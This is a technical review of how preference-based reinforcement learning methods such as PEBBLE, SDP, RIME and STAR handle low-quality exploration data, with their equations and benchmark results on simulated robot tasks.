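# Handling sub-optimal exploration transitions in preference-based reinforcement learning

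## How preference-based reinforcement learning comes to hold low-quality exploration data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At every step the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward, which it tries to accumulate. Preference-based reinforcement learning is for tasks where nobody can write down a satisfactory reward. A teacher (a person, or a program standing in for one) compares short stretches of the agent's behaviour, and a neural network trained on those comparisons supplies the reward. Many methods let the agent act for a while before the first comparison. By then its memory holds thousands of steps of mostly poor behaviour, without rewards that are meaningful for the task, and an engineer has to decide what to do with them.

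Researchers learn rewards from human preferences because hand-written rewards often miss what their designers wanted. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which introduced an algorithm that several later methods build on, describes a simulated two-legged walker that earned top scores under a benchmark's own reward while walking on one leg. After 200 comparisons by a human trainer, a role the authors filled themselves, it walked on both. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) found that hand-written rewards for drone acrobatics agreed with human judgement 60.7% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

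### The learning loop

The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1. PEBBLE sets it to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as one received now.

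*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) dropped the assumption that the environment supplies $r$ and relied instead on a human overseer, or teacher, who can compare segments, which are short runs of consecutive steps. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides the resulting loop into four repeating phases. First, the current policy, which is random at the start, acts in the environment, and the algorithm stores the segments without rewards. Second, the algorithm draws pairs of stored segments and asks the teacher which segment in each pair is better. Third, a reward model, the network that predicts a reward $\hat r$ for each state and action, trains on the answers. Fourth, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses the predicted rewards to improve the policy.

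The reward model predicts one number per step, while the teacher only passes judgement on whole segments. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, connects the two. For segments $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$ it gives the probability that the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$:

$$P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0]=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^0_t,a^0_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}$$

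Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 12 over $\sigma^1$ and to 10 over $\sigma^0$. The predicted probability that $\sigma^1$ is preferred is then $e^{12}/(e^{12}+e^{10})=1/(1+e^{-2})\approx 0.88$. PEBBLE uses 50-step segments on its locomotion tasks, where a gap of 2 averages only 0.04 per step, so small per-step differences in predicted reward can produce fairly confident predictions.

Training then lowers the cross-entropy between the prediction and the teacher's actual answer $y$, averaged over the set $\mathcal D$ of judged pairs:

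$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E_{(\sigma^0,\sigma^1,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[y(0)\log P[\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1]+y(1)\log P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0]\Big]$$

The answer $y$ is $(0,1)$ if the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$, $(1,0)$ if the teacher prefers $\sigma^0$, and $(0.5,0.5)$ for a tie. In the worked example, the loss is about 0.13 if the teacher picks $\sigma^1$ and about 2.13 if the teacher picks $\sigma^0$, so the second answer changes the reward model much more.

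The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums. If the predicted reward of every state and action increases by 0.1, both sums rise by 5, but the probability stays at 0.88 and the loss does not change. The reward model can therefore learn from comparisons which behaviour is better, but not the overall level of the reward.

Because human time is expensive, most experiments in this field use a simulated teacher. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, starts with a program that adds up the task's true reward over each segment and always picks the segment with the larger sum. It then degrades that program in ways meant to resemble people. One version draws its answers at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, another gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and a third puts more weight on the end of the segment. A fourth declares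 segments with similar sums equal, and a fifth skips a pair when neither sum reaches a threshold. The agent never sees the true reward.

### Why old steps stay in use

Each step of the agent leaves behind a transition: the state, the action, the next state and a reward label, $(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1},r_t)$. The algorithm puts it in a replay buffer. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the reinforcement learning algorithm underneath PEBBLE, trains two networks on random draws from that buffer. The critic, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and SAC fits it by shrinking the squared gap

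$$\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-r_t-\gamma\,\bar V(s_{t+1})\big)^2$$

where $\bar V$ is the estimated value of the next state, computed from a delayed copy of the critic, with a bonus for keeping the choice of action random. The actor is the policy itself. It shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly, again with a bonus for randomness.

The squared gap does not depend on which policy produced the transition, so SAC can keep learning from steps taken by a poor early policy. Algorithms with this property are called off-policy. Christiano and colleagues had used on-policy algorithms, which train on the current policy's behaviour. These cope better with a reward that keeps changing while the reward model trains, but they need much more experience. With 1,400 comparisons, Lee and colleagues' PEBBLE reached the level of SAC trained on the true reward in three locomotion tasks. Their on-policy baseline,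 with up to 2,100 comparisons, performed worse than the same algorithm trained on the true reward.

The switch to off-policy learning makes early data matter for longer. An on-policy agent discards its early transitions after learning from them, but an off-policy agent stores them in a replay buffer and can train its critic on them hundreds of thousands of steps later, using whatever reward labels they have at that point. To keep the labels current, PEBBLE relabels the whole buffer after each update of the reward model.

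### Why exploration comes before feedback

A new agent moves mostly at random. It reaches few kinds of states and does nothing coherent, so the first pairs of segments it gives a teacher to compare are hard to tell apart. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, such pairs provide little information. If one segment's true rewards add up to 0.5 and the other's to 0.3, a teacher who answers according to the formula picks the better one with probability 0.55. B-Pref's skipping teacher gives no answer when both segments lack the desired behaviour.

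*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) mainly targets the similarity between segments, by training several deliberately different agents at once. In its simulations, the performance of existing methods drops substantially when the teacher errs on pairs with similar returns. However, Lee and colleagues found in B-Pref that on Quadruped, a four-legged robot, the query selection methods that drew more verdicts of "equal" also led to higher returns, presumably because they picked pairs about which the reward model was uncertain. That finding covers a whole run with 2,000 queries. It provides little evidence about the first session, when the reward model has seen no feedback and its uncertainty reflects only random initial weights.

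Most of the data from before the first query comes from a random policy, which picks actions without regard to the state, or from state-entropy exploration, which PEBBLE made part of preference-based learning in 2021. Muslimani and Taylor (2024) introduced Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP) in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. For their main experiments, they collected 50,000 transitions with a random policy and 9,000 steps with state-entropy exploration. Together, these equal about 12% of the 500,000 training steps in Walker-walk, one of their tasks.

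State-entropy exploration gives the agent a temporary reward for going where it has not been. The quantity to maximise is the entropy of the states it visits, $\mathcal H(s)=-\mathbb E[\log p(s)]$, which is high when visits spread widely and low when they pile up in one region. The density $p$ is unknown and hard to estimate when a state has many dimensions, so PEBBLE works from distances instead. Let $s^k_t$ be the $k$-th nearest neighbour of state $s_t$ among the states in the buffer. If that neighbour is far away, few recorded states lie around $s_t$ and the density there is low. More exactly, a ball around $s_t$ that reaches out to the neighbour holds about $k$ of the $N$ recorded states, and in $q$ dimensions its volume grows as the distance to the power $q$. The density is therefore roughly $k/N$ divided by that volume, and its negative logarithm is $q$ times the logarithm of the distance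 plus constants. Dropping the constants and the factor $q$ leaves the exploration reward:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t)=\log\lVert s_t-s^k_t\rVert$$

A state whose neighbour is at distance 2 gets an exploration reward of 0.69, and one whose neighbour is at distance 0.5 gets −0.69. PEBBLE divides these rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation, stores each transition with its exploration reward as the label, and uses SAC to train the policy on the stored transitions. The phase lasts 10,000 steps.

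The exploration reward does not depend on the task, so a robot that topples into a new posture can earn as much as one that takes its first proper stride. The exploration phase gives the teacher more varied behavior to look at, which seems to help. On Quadruped-walk with 1,400 comparisons, adding the phase to PEBBLE improved learning speed and final performance. Adding it to the on-policy baseline also helped on the Quadruped and Walker tasks.

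This practice is still in use. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), whose method *RIME* copes with wrong answers from teachers, call pre-training followed by online training widely adopted. The algorithm of Driss and colleagues still starts with unsupervised exploration, and Merk and colleagues use PEBBLE's entropy reward for their drones because, they argue, the policy has no other guidance until the reward model has trained. Pre-training is not strictly necessary, since *UBP2* (2026) describes its method as the first with a learned model of the environment's dynamics to learn the reward from scratch without any interactions collected beforehand. But someone who adopts an existing preference-based algorithm today will very likely inherit an exploration phase and the data it produces.

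### What makes a transition sub-optimal

In everyday use any behaviour short of the best is sub-optimal. Muslimani and Taylor mean something much narrower. They count a segment as sub-optimal if every one of its steps satisfies

$$r(s_t,a_t)-r_{\min}<\epsilon$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $r_{\min}$ is the lowest reward the environment can give and $\epsilon$ is some small positive number. A sub-optimal transition is a single step that meets the condition. Since the condition applies to each step and not to the total, one good stride among 49 useless ones disqualifies the segment. The condition also concerns immediate reward only. Where a task pays nothing until the moment of success, the steps that lead up to success meet it just as well as aimless ones do, even though an agent needs them.

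Nobody can run this test in a real application, because it requires the true reward, and a teacher is needed only when the true reward is unavailable. Muslimani and Taylor acknowledge this limitation. They instead collect data in a way that they expect to satisfy the condition, such as with a random policy, and treat all of it as sub-optimal.

In simulation, the true rewards make it possible to check the guess that exploration data is low-quality. In tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots, the true rewards of Muslimani and Taylor's random-policy transitions are close to the minimum of zero. This is good support for the guess, but only for random policies on those tasks. Entropy exploration is a less clear case, since an agent that seeks out unfamiliar states may well come across rewarding ones. In their settings, Muslimani and Taylor treat the 9,000 entropy-exploration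 steps as sub-optimal in Cheetah-run and most other tasks, but not in Walker-walk, Cartpole-swingup or Quadruped-walk with preference feedback.

### Where an exploration transition takes effect

A recorded step can influence training through the query pool, the training of the reward model and the replay buffer. The query pool, which Lee and colleagues call the annotation buffer in B-Pref, is the store from which the algorithm draws segments for the teacher to judge. It is easy to confuse with the replay buffer because new steps usually go into both. Only the replay buffer, which supplies the critic's training data, needs a reward label for each entry. Muslimani and Taylor keep the two separate, so they can put a transition in one and leave it out of the other.

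Exploration data in the query pool use up the teacher's feedback. Driss and colleagues criticise PEBBLE for drawing its queries from outdated behaviour, so that the teacher's answers lag behind what the agent now does. This is a serious loss when the feedback budget is small. Muslimani and Taylor, for example, allow 100 comparisons in Walker-walk and request 20 at a time, so a first session made up entirely of exploration segments would use up a fifth of the total.

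Exploration data reach the reward model through the judged pairs, or more directly by attaching a reward label to each transition and training the model to predict it, as SDP does. Either way, because the reward model is a single network, training it to predict a low reward in one state tends to lower its predictions in similar states, including some that the agent will need to pass through later.

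In the replay buffer the label goes straight into the critic's target, where errors build up. Suppose every reward is wrong by the same amount $e$. The critic's estimate for a state is then wrong by $e$ from the present step, plus $\gamma e$ from the next one, plus $\gamma^2 e$ from the one after that, and so on:

$$e+\gamma e+\gamma^2 e+\dots=\frac{e}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.1 per step becomes an error of 10 in the long-run value. If the reward is at most 1 per step, no state's value can exceed 100, so the critic would be off by a tenth of that maximum. The error builds up gradually, reaching only about 4 over 50 steps.

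An error that is the same for every transition may do no harm by itself. In a task without early termination, it shifts all values equally and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. It also leaves the comparison loss unchanged, as the worked case showed. The error becomes harmful when it affects only some transitions, as happens when exploration data get a special label and later data do not. The critic then learns a difference in value between two regions that comes from the labelling and not from the task. The reward model is at least as sensitive to uneven errors. If two 50-step segments have equal true rewards but the predictions for one are too low by 0.1 per step, the predicted sums differ by 5, and the Bradley-Terry probability that the other segment is preferred rises from 0.5 to 0.993.

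Such an error matters more the further the false label is from the true reward. A label of zero is nearly correct for a transition whose true reward is 0.01, but badly wrong for one whose true reward is 0.8. An engineer can't tell which kind is in the buffer just from knowing where a transition came from.

Low-quality exploration transitions can be handled in four broad ways. The first is to keep every transition and replace its reward with the reward model's latest prediction each time that model changes. The second, minimum-reward labelling, assigns all of these transitions the lowest reward of the task without consulting a teacher. The third labels each transition according to how uncertain the reward model is about it. The fourth excludes the exploration data from one or more of the query pool, the replay buffer and the reward model's training set.

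## Keeping all exploration data and relabelling it with the learned reward

PEBBLE (Lee et al.) keeps every transition, including those from exploration, in the replay buffer and relabels them all whenever the reward model changes. Many later preference-based algorithms have adopted this approach.

### One transition under three reward models

PEBBLE works as follows:

1. During the exploration phase, the agent stores each transition with its exploration reward.
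2. When the phase ends, PEBBLE keeps the policy and the buffer. According to *RIME*, it resets the critic, so the agent starts on the task with a fresh estimate of long-term value.
3. The teacher judges a batch of segment pairs, and the reward model trains on all the answers so far.
4. The reward model predicts a reward for every transition in the buffer, and this prediction overwrites the old label.
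5. The agent acts for another 20,000 steps (in the locomotion tasks) and stores each new transition with the current prediction. Meanwhile SAC trains on random draws from the whole buffer. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the feedback budget runs out.

With 1,400 comparisons per task, Walker-walk and Cheetah-run have 10 sessions of 140, and Quadruped-walk has 20 sessions of 70. The reward model therefore gives each transition from Quadruped-walk's exploration phase 20 successive labels.

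This table uses invented numbers for two exploration transitions of a simulated walker. In one, the robot falls into a posture it has never been in. In the other, it stays upright and shifts its weight, as it has done many times before.

| Label in the buffer | Toppling | Shifting weight upright |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration phase | 0.70 | −0.70 |
| After feedback session 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After feedback session 2 | −0.20 | 0.15 |
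| After feedback session 3 | −0.60 | 0.45 |

The exploration reward favours the fall because the posture is new. If no segment in the first session contains a fall, the reward model has no evidence about falling, and its output of 0.30 is arbitrary. In the second session, one segment with a fall loses its comparison, and in the third, several do. The label for toppling drops below the label for the upright step and keeps dropping. Without relabelling, it would have stayed at 0.70, higher than any label the third reward model assigns to the upright step.

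Relabelling changes the critic's training targets immediately, but the critic only moves towards them as SAC trains. During the 20,000 steps between the first and second sessions, the critic learns that toppling is the better of the two. Some of that error will have spread to the values of neighbouring states by the time the label changes.

The exploration data also lose influence as the buffer grows. In these tasks, SAC samples batches of 1,024 transitions. Right after the exploration phase, every transition in a batch comes from that phase. After 20,000 more steps, about a third do, and when the buffer holds 500,000 transitions, about 20 of the 1,024 do. The labels on exploration data therefore matter most at the start, when the reward model has been trained on the least feedback.

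### What the ablations measured

Lee and colleagues also measured the effect of relabelling in the Quadruped-walk experiment that tested the exploration phase, with ten runs per variant. Relabelling alone brought a large improvement, and adding the exploration phase improved results further.

This is good evidence for relabelling, at least on one task. It is weaker evidence for keeping exploration transitions, because the exploration phase gives PEBBLE a policy that already moves around and more varied segments for the teacher, as well as 10,000 transitions for the critic. The ablation has no variant that keeps the policy and the segments but deletes the transitions from the replay buffer. The on-policy baseline also gained from the exploration phase, although it discards old transitions, which suggests that at least part of the benefit doesn't depend on keeping them. Lee and colleagues argue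 that PEBBLE can benefit more because it can also train its policy on the exploration data. That's plausible, but their experiment doesn't separate this effect from the others.

### Labels where the teacher has judged nothing

PEBBLE overwrites every label in the buffer, but the teacher's answers bear directly on only some of them. Suppose the teacher prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^0$, and let $P$ be the probability that the reward model gave to this answer. The derivative of the comparison loss with respect to the predicted reward of a single step is

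$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \hat r(s,a)}=\begin{cases}-(1-P) & \text{for a step in }\sigma^1\\ +(1-P) & \text{for a step in }\sigma^0\\ 0 & \text{for a step in neither}\end{cases}$$

At $P=0.5$, training pushes the predictions for all 50 steps of the preferred segment up equally, and those for the other segment down. The loss doesn't directly depend on predictions for steps outside both segments, but these still change because the network uses the same weights for every state. The direction of the change depends on how the network generalises.

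The smallest budget Lee and colleagues tried in Quadruped-walk was 400 comparisons, with 20 pairs per session. Twenty pairs contain 40 segments of 50 steps, so the first session covers at most 2,000 of the 10,000 exploration steps. A barely trained network labels the other 8,000 or more by extrapolation. At that point, these steps make up most of the critic's training data.

Some of these errors correct themselves. If a label is too high, the agent tends to visit that region, so new segments from it enter the query pool and the teacher can rank them lower. A label that is too low is harder to correct because the agent tends to stay away, so the correction depends on the algorithm picking an old exploration segment for a query. PEBBLE can favour query pairs on which the three networks in its reward model disagree, or pairs whose predicted outcome is close to even. Both rules beat random selection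 on Quadruped, but not on Walker or Cheetah.

The problem seems to fade with enough feedback. On six robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a standard manipulation benchmark, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward. It used up to 10,000 comparisons on four of the tasks and up to 50,000 on the other two, far more than most people would be willing to answer.

### Starting the reward model from novelty

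*RIME* deals with the untrained reward model by training it before the teacher gives any answers. Cheng and colleagues describe a sharp drop in performance when the agent switches from exploration to learning from feedback. They show it in Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, after 20,000 steps of exploration and with 30% of the teacher's answers wrong. They attribute the drop to a new critic, which learns from a reward model biased by noisy answers and then gives the policy a poor signal that erases what it gained during exploration.

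Their remedy is a warm start, in which the reward model learns to predict the exploration reward. Because the reward model's output lies between −1 and 1, RIME first rescales the exploration reward to fit:

$$r^{\text{int}}_{\text{norm}}(s_t)=\text{clip}\left(\frac{r^{\text{int}}(s_t)-\bar r}{3\sigma_r},\,-1+\delta,\,1-\delta\right)$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the exploration rewards, and $\delta$ is a small positive number. A state whose exploration reward is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean gets a normalized reward of 0.5. RIME trains the reward model to reduce $\tfrac12(\hat r-r^{\text{int}}_{\text{norm}})^2$ on the exploration transitions. When exploration ends, it keeps the policy, the critic and the reward model, which all fit the same reward.

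RIME also uses a trained reward model to filter the teacher's answers, dropping those that conflict strongly with the model's predictions and reversing those that conflict most. Filtering with an untrained reward model is unreliable, and early mistakes can compound. The ablation tested the warm start and the filter separately, with five runs per variant. The Walker-walk figures are true returns per episode, out of 1,000, and the Button-press figures are success rates in percent.

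| Variant | Walker-walk, 10% wrong answers | Walker-walk, 30% wrong | Button-press, 10% wrong | Button-press, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 749 | 431 | 93.1 | 22.0 |
| Warm start only | 821 | 483 | 92.7 | 25.8 |
| Filter only | 688 | 457 | 97.2 | 64.7 |
| Both (RIME) | 909 | 741 | 99.9 | 80.0 |

On its own, the warm start adds 72 and 52 points in Walker-walk, where the standard deviations are between 93 and 157, and makes little difference in Button-press. Together with the filter, it adds 221 and 284 points in Walker-walk. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the filter a better starting point, and someone with an accurate teacher has less reason to expect a gain. The runs with the warm start also keep the critic, which PEBBLE resets, so the table can't show which of the two changes helps.

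RIME's warm start assumes that unfamiliar states are valuable, so in the invented example the fall begins with a high reward and the familiar upright step with a low one. This does no lasting harm if the teacher's answers quickly reverse the ranking, and it helps if unfamiliar states tend to be worth visiting. Minimum-reward labelling assumes that exploration reached nothing of value and would give both transitions the same low reward, which is about right for the fall but wrong for the upright step. Novelty is the better guess when the valuable states are rare, as when a robot arm seldom touches the button it has to press.

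Randomly initialising the reward model builds in no deliberate assumption of either kind, but the initial reward predictions depend on the random seed, so two runs of the same algorithm can start with opposite rankings of the same exploration data. Verma and Kambhampati addressed this in 2023 with data-driven reward initialisation, which reduces the differences between seeds.

### Restraining the values that build on the labels

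A wrong reward does more damage once the critic has learned long-term values from it. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposed SEER, which keeps PEBBLE's relabelling but constrains both the reward model and the critic. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presented a closely related method.

The restraint on the reward model targets overfitting. If the teacher prefers one segment, the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap between the two predicted sums grows, so training always rewards more confidence. STAR trains towards a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1, and the best gap is then finite:

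$$\sum_t\hat r(s^0_t,a^0_t)-\sum_t\hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the value in STAR's settings, the gap is 2.94, or about 0.06 per step over 50 steps.

The restraint on the critic concerns actions that the agent has never tried. To value a transition, the critic needs an estimate for the next state, and that estimate can involve an action with no record in the buffer. The network has to guess, and because the policy prefers actions with high estimates, it tends to pick those whose guesses are too high. SEER and STAR therefore learn a second, conservative estimate $\hat Q$. For tasks with a finite list of actions, the update is

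$$\hat Q(s,a)\leftarrow\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\Big[\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'\in\partial\mathcal A(s')}\hat Q(s',a')\Big]$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed frequency of each next state and $\partial\mathcal A(s')$ contains only the actions that the buffer records for $s'$. To take an invented case, suppose the best recorded action in the next state has a value of 3, while the network guesses 8 for an action nobody has tried. With a reward of 0.5 and $\gamma=0.99$, an ordinary target would be 8.42 and the conservative one is 3.47. For continuous actions such as joint torques, a network with a softened maximum does the same job, and a penalty keeps the policy close to the one that the conservative estimate implies.

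For finite problems, Bai and colleagues prove that the conservative estimate converges to a value no higher than the optimal one, and equal to it if the buffer covers every state and action. Exploration data are therefore useful for their breadth, because each additional recorded action makes the estimate less pessimistic. But the estimate only protects against actions missing from the buffer, so if a recorded exploration transition has an arbitrary label of 0.8, the estimate includes the whole 0.8. Limiting the gap between judged segments doesn't directly fix the label either if the teacher hasn't judged anything similar.

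Even so, the results with little feedback are strong. Bai and colleagues used error-free simulated teachers, five runs per task, and between 100 and 4,000 comparisons. All the preference-based methods began with unsupervised exploration, so the differences between them come from later steps. Scores are given as fractions of SAC's score with the true reward.

| Method | Three locomotion tasks | Three Meta-World tasks | Average |
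|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.704 | 0.358 | 0.531 |
| MRN, the strongest earlier method in the comparison | 0.781 | 0.614 | 0.698 |
| STAR | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.941 |

PEBBLE scored 0.358 on Meta-World, whereas it matched SAC under the much larger budgets of Lee and colleagues. Both of STAR's restraints seem to matter. In Cheetah-run, with 100 comparisons, the full method reached a return of 713.5, compared with 609.2 without the limit on the reward gap, 579.7 without the conservative critic and 491.5 without either. The full method's success rates in the same ablation, 65% in Window-open and 81% in Sweep-into, are puzzling because they fit a Meta-World score of 1.000 only if SAC with the true reward also failed fairly often.

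Bai and colleagues also compared the critic's estimates in Cheetah-run with the policy's actual returns under the true reward. STAR overestimated by 7%, MRN by 25% and SURF, another method built on PEBBLE, by 32%. Some of this overestimation may come from the reward model rather than the critic, since predicted rewards that are too high everywhere would also raise the critic's estimates.

The advantage is smaller on fixed datasets, where the agent collects no data itself. Bai and colleagues claim a 29.7% improvement over the best earlier methods on D4RL, a standard collection of such datasets. But by their own totals, STAR scores only 3% to 5% higher than DTR, the strongest earlier preference-based method there.

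### Learning from exploration data without reward labels

All the methods so far attach some reward to each exploration transition before the critic uses it. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, avoid this with FB-PbRL, which first learns where actions lead and brings in preferences afterwards. The idea rests on the successor measure $\mathcal M^\pi$, which counts how often the agent will visit each state and action in future, with later visits counting for less. The value of an action is then

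$$Q^\pi_r(s,a)=\sum_{(s',a')}\mathcal M^\pi(s,a,\{(s',a')\})\,r(s',a')$$

Only the second factor depends on the reward, so the agent can learn about $\mathcal M^\pi$ from exploration data whatever the task turns out to be.

FB-PbRL approximates the successor measure by the product of two learned vectors, $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a')$, where $z$ is a third vector that represents the task. To find $z$, it averages $B$ over the steps of each judged segment, which gives $b^+$ for the preferred segment and $b^-$ for the other, and minimises

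$$\mathcal L(z)=-\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{\exp(z^\top b^+)}{\exp(z^\top b^+)+\exp(z^\top b^-)}\right]$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with $z^\top b$ in place of the summed reward. FB-PbRL trains no separate reward model, but under the derivation's assumptions, $B(s,a)^\top z$ acts as an implied reward for every step. The teacher's answers only have to determine the few hundred entries of $z$, because the agent has already learned the features $B$ from reward-free data. In the full method, the answers also fine-tune those features.

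The data come from the same kind of source as PEBBLE's exploration phase. For the locomotion and maze tasks, Yang and colleagues used recordings of agents that sought novelty through random network distillation, which rewards an agent for reaching states where a network's predictions are still poor. Each environment had 5 million transitions, 500 times as many as PEBBLE collects before the first query, and the agent trained on them could not gather more.

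With 2,000 comparisons from a simulated teacher, FB-PbRL averaged a return of 622 over four Cheetah tasks, against 313 for the best earlier offline method. On Quadruped, it averaged 847 against 631. Yang and colleagues also tried the same pre-training with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, which scored 537 on Cheetah and 714 on Quadruped. Most of the gain on Cheetah therefore appears even with a reward model, while more of the gain on Quadruped comes from removing it.

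The exploration data still need to cover the environment well. In a maze with four rooms, FB-PbRL averaged 927 when the goal was in the top-left room, where the agent starts, but only 6 when it was in the bottom-right room. Yang and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to the exploration data, which cover the maze unevenly, and to the limited information in the preferences. They report only preliminary results for a version that keeps collecting data, so there is little evidence yet of how the approach would work for an agent that explores for 10,000 steps and then starts asking for feedback.

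## Measured effects of minimum-reward labelling with simulated and human teachers

Most of the evidence on minimum-reward labelling in preference-based learning comes from the paper that introduced SDP. SDP starts the reward model and the agent on low-quality transitions labelled with the task's lowest reward, and keeps those transitions out of the query pool. Muslimani and Taylor tested SDP with simulated teachers on nine tasks and with 16 people on two. They report that it often greatly improves learning and never significantly harms it. The improvements are well supported, but the claim of no significant harm is weaker than it sounds.

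### What the experiments compared

Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to PEBBLE and to three algorithms built on it, RUNE, SURF and MRN, and compared each with its original form. RUNE gives the agent a bonus for visiting states where the predictions of the networks in its reward model differ. SURF uses the reward model's high-confidence predictions in place of the teacher's answers to some queries, and also trains on cropped segments. MRN adjusts the reward model according to how well the critic fits the teacher's answers.

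The experiments used four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and five from Meta-World, with an error-free simulated teacher. Each algorithm ran five times on each task, with different random seeds. Every 10,000 steps, the policy was frozen and its results were averaged over ten episodes, using the true return (out of 1,000) on the control tasks and the success rate on Meta-World.

The experiments measured performance at the end of training and the area under the learning curve (AUC), which is also higher when an agent learns early. In Walker-walk, with about 50 evaluations per run, PEBBLE's AUC of 7,572 corresponds to an average return of roughly 151 over all of training, and SDP + PEBBLE's 18,459 corresponds to about 369.

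Every baseline also received SDP's 50,000 random-policy transitions, for use by both its reward model and its agent. SDP's gain must therefore come from how it uses these transitions rather than from having more data for the critic.

However, the extra data may also have made the baselines worse. The random transitions seem to have entered the baselines' query pools. If so, in Walker-walk, where the algorithm picks segments uniformly, about 85% of the segments in the first session would come from the random policy (50,000 of 59,000 steps). An engineer running plain PEBBLE wouldn't have this problem, because they wouldn't need to collect the random data. The experiments are therefore good evidence that SDP beats the usual treatment of the same data, but weaker evidence that it beats discarding the data.

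Some of the baseline scores are low. MRN averaged 78% of SAC's score on the three locomotion tasks of Bai and colleagues, but here it reaches only 22% on both Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk. Differences in budget or settings could also explain this.

### Results with comparisons

In the 2025 version of Muslimani and Taylor's paper, SDP significantly improved final performance or AUC in 23 of the 36 comparisons. The table shows final performance for PEBBLE, with and without SDP, and how many of the four algorithms improved significantly on either measure. SAC learns from the true reward. Its scores come from Muslimani and Taylor's 2024 version, which did not include Cartpole-swingup.

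| Task | Teacher's comparisons | PEBBLE | SDP + PEBBLE | SAC | Algorithms that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 48 | 226 | 534 | – | 4 |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 174 | 490 | 961 | 4 |
| Cheetah-run | 200 | 583 | 705 | 794 | 1 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 350 | 753 | 913 | 3 |
| Hammer | 7,500 | 10% | 66% | 100% | 4 |
| Door-unlock | 500 | 42% | 80% | 100% | 2 |
| Door-lock | 500 | 38% | 80% | 96% | 1 |
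| Drawer-open | 1,000 | 4% | 36% | 100% | 3 |
| Window-open | 200 | 34% | 54% | 100% | 1 |

SDP helps most where the original algorithms barely learn. On Hammer, the four baselines succeed 0% to 10% of the time, and adding SDP raises this to between 36% and 68%. On Cheetah-run, the baselines already score between 583 and 728, which leaves little room to improve before reaching SAC's 794, and only PEBBLE gains significantly. Door-lock looks similar, since RUNE, SURF and MRN succeed 62% to 70% of the time without SDP. Window-open fits this pattern less well. All four averages rise by 20 to 52 percentage points, but the runs vary so much that only one gain is significant.

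SDP also makes the choice of algorithm matter less on some tasks. On Quadruped-walk, the four algorithms score between 200 (MRN) and 551 (SURF) without SDP, and between 704 and 768 with it. This suggests that the handling of early data limits performance on this task more than the differences between the algorithms do. On Walker-walk, scores still vary widely with SDP, and the best combination, SDP + MRN, reaches only 672, about 70% of SAC's score.

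PEBBLE gains most consistently, on eight of the nine tasks. The published tables show seven gains for RUNE and four for SURF, but they appear to have swapped the two algorithms' p-values on Door-unlock and Window-open. On Door-unlock, RUNE's success rate rises from 26% to 36% (printed p = 0.02), while SURF's rises from 20% to 80% (printed p = 0.354). Recalculating from the averages and intervals gives SURF the smaller p-value. Window-open has the same problem, and the 2024 version marks SURF as significant on both tasks and RUNE on neither. The corrected counts are five for RUNE and six for SURF. MRN has four, and the total stays at 23.

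### Results with numerical ratings

In a smaller set of experiments, the simulated teacher rated one segment at a time instead of comparing two. Its rating $y$ is the sum of the segment's true rewards, and the reward model trains to reduce

$$\Big(y-\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2$$

Muslimani and Taylor call PEBBLE with this loss R-PEBBLE. The final returns are:

| Task | Ratings | R-PEBBLE | SDP + R-PEBBLE | SAC |
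|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 100 | 363 | 931 | 961 |
| Cheetah-run | 60 | 522 | 863 | 794 |
| Quadruped-walk | 200 | 544 | 777 | 913 |

The paper reports significant gains on all three tasks, in both final performance and AUC, and describes SDP's final performance as comparable to SAC's. That description is fair for Walker-walk and Cheetah-run. On Quadruped-walk, SDP's average is 15% below SAC's, and its interval of ±157 also overlaps with R-PEBBLE's.

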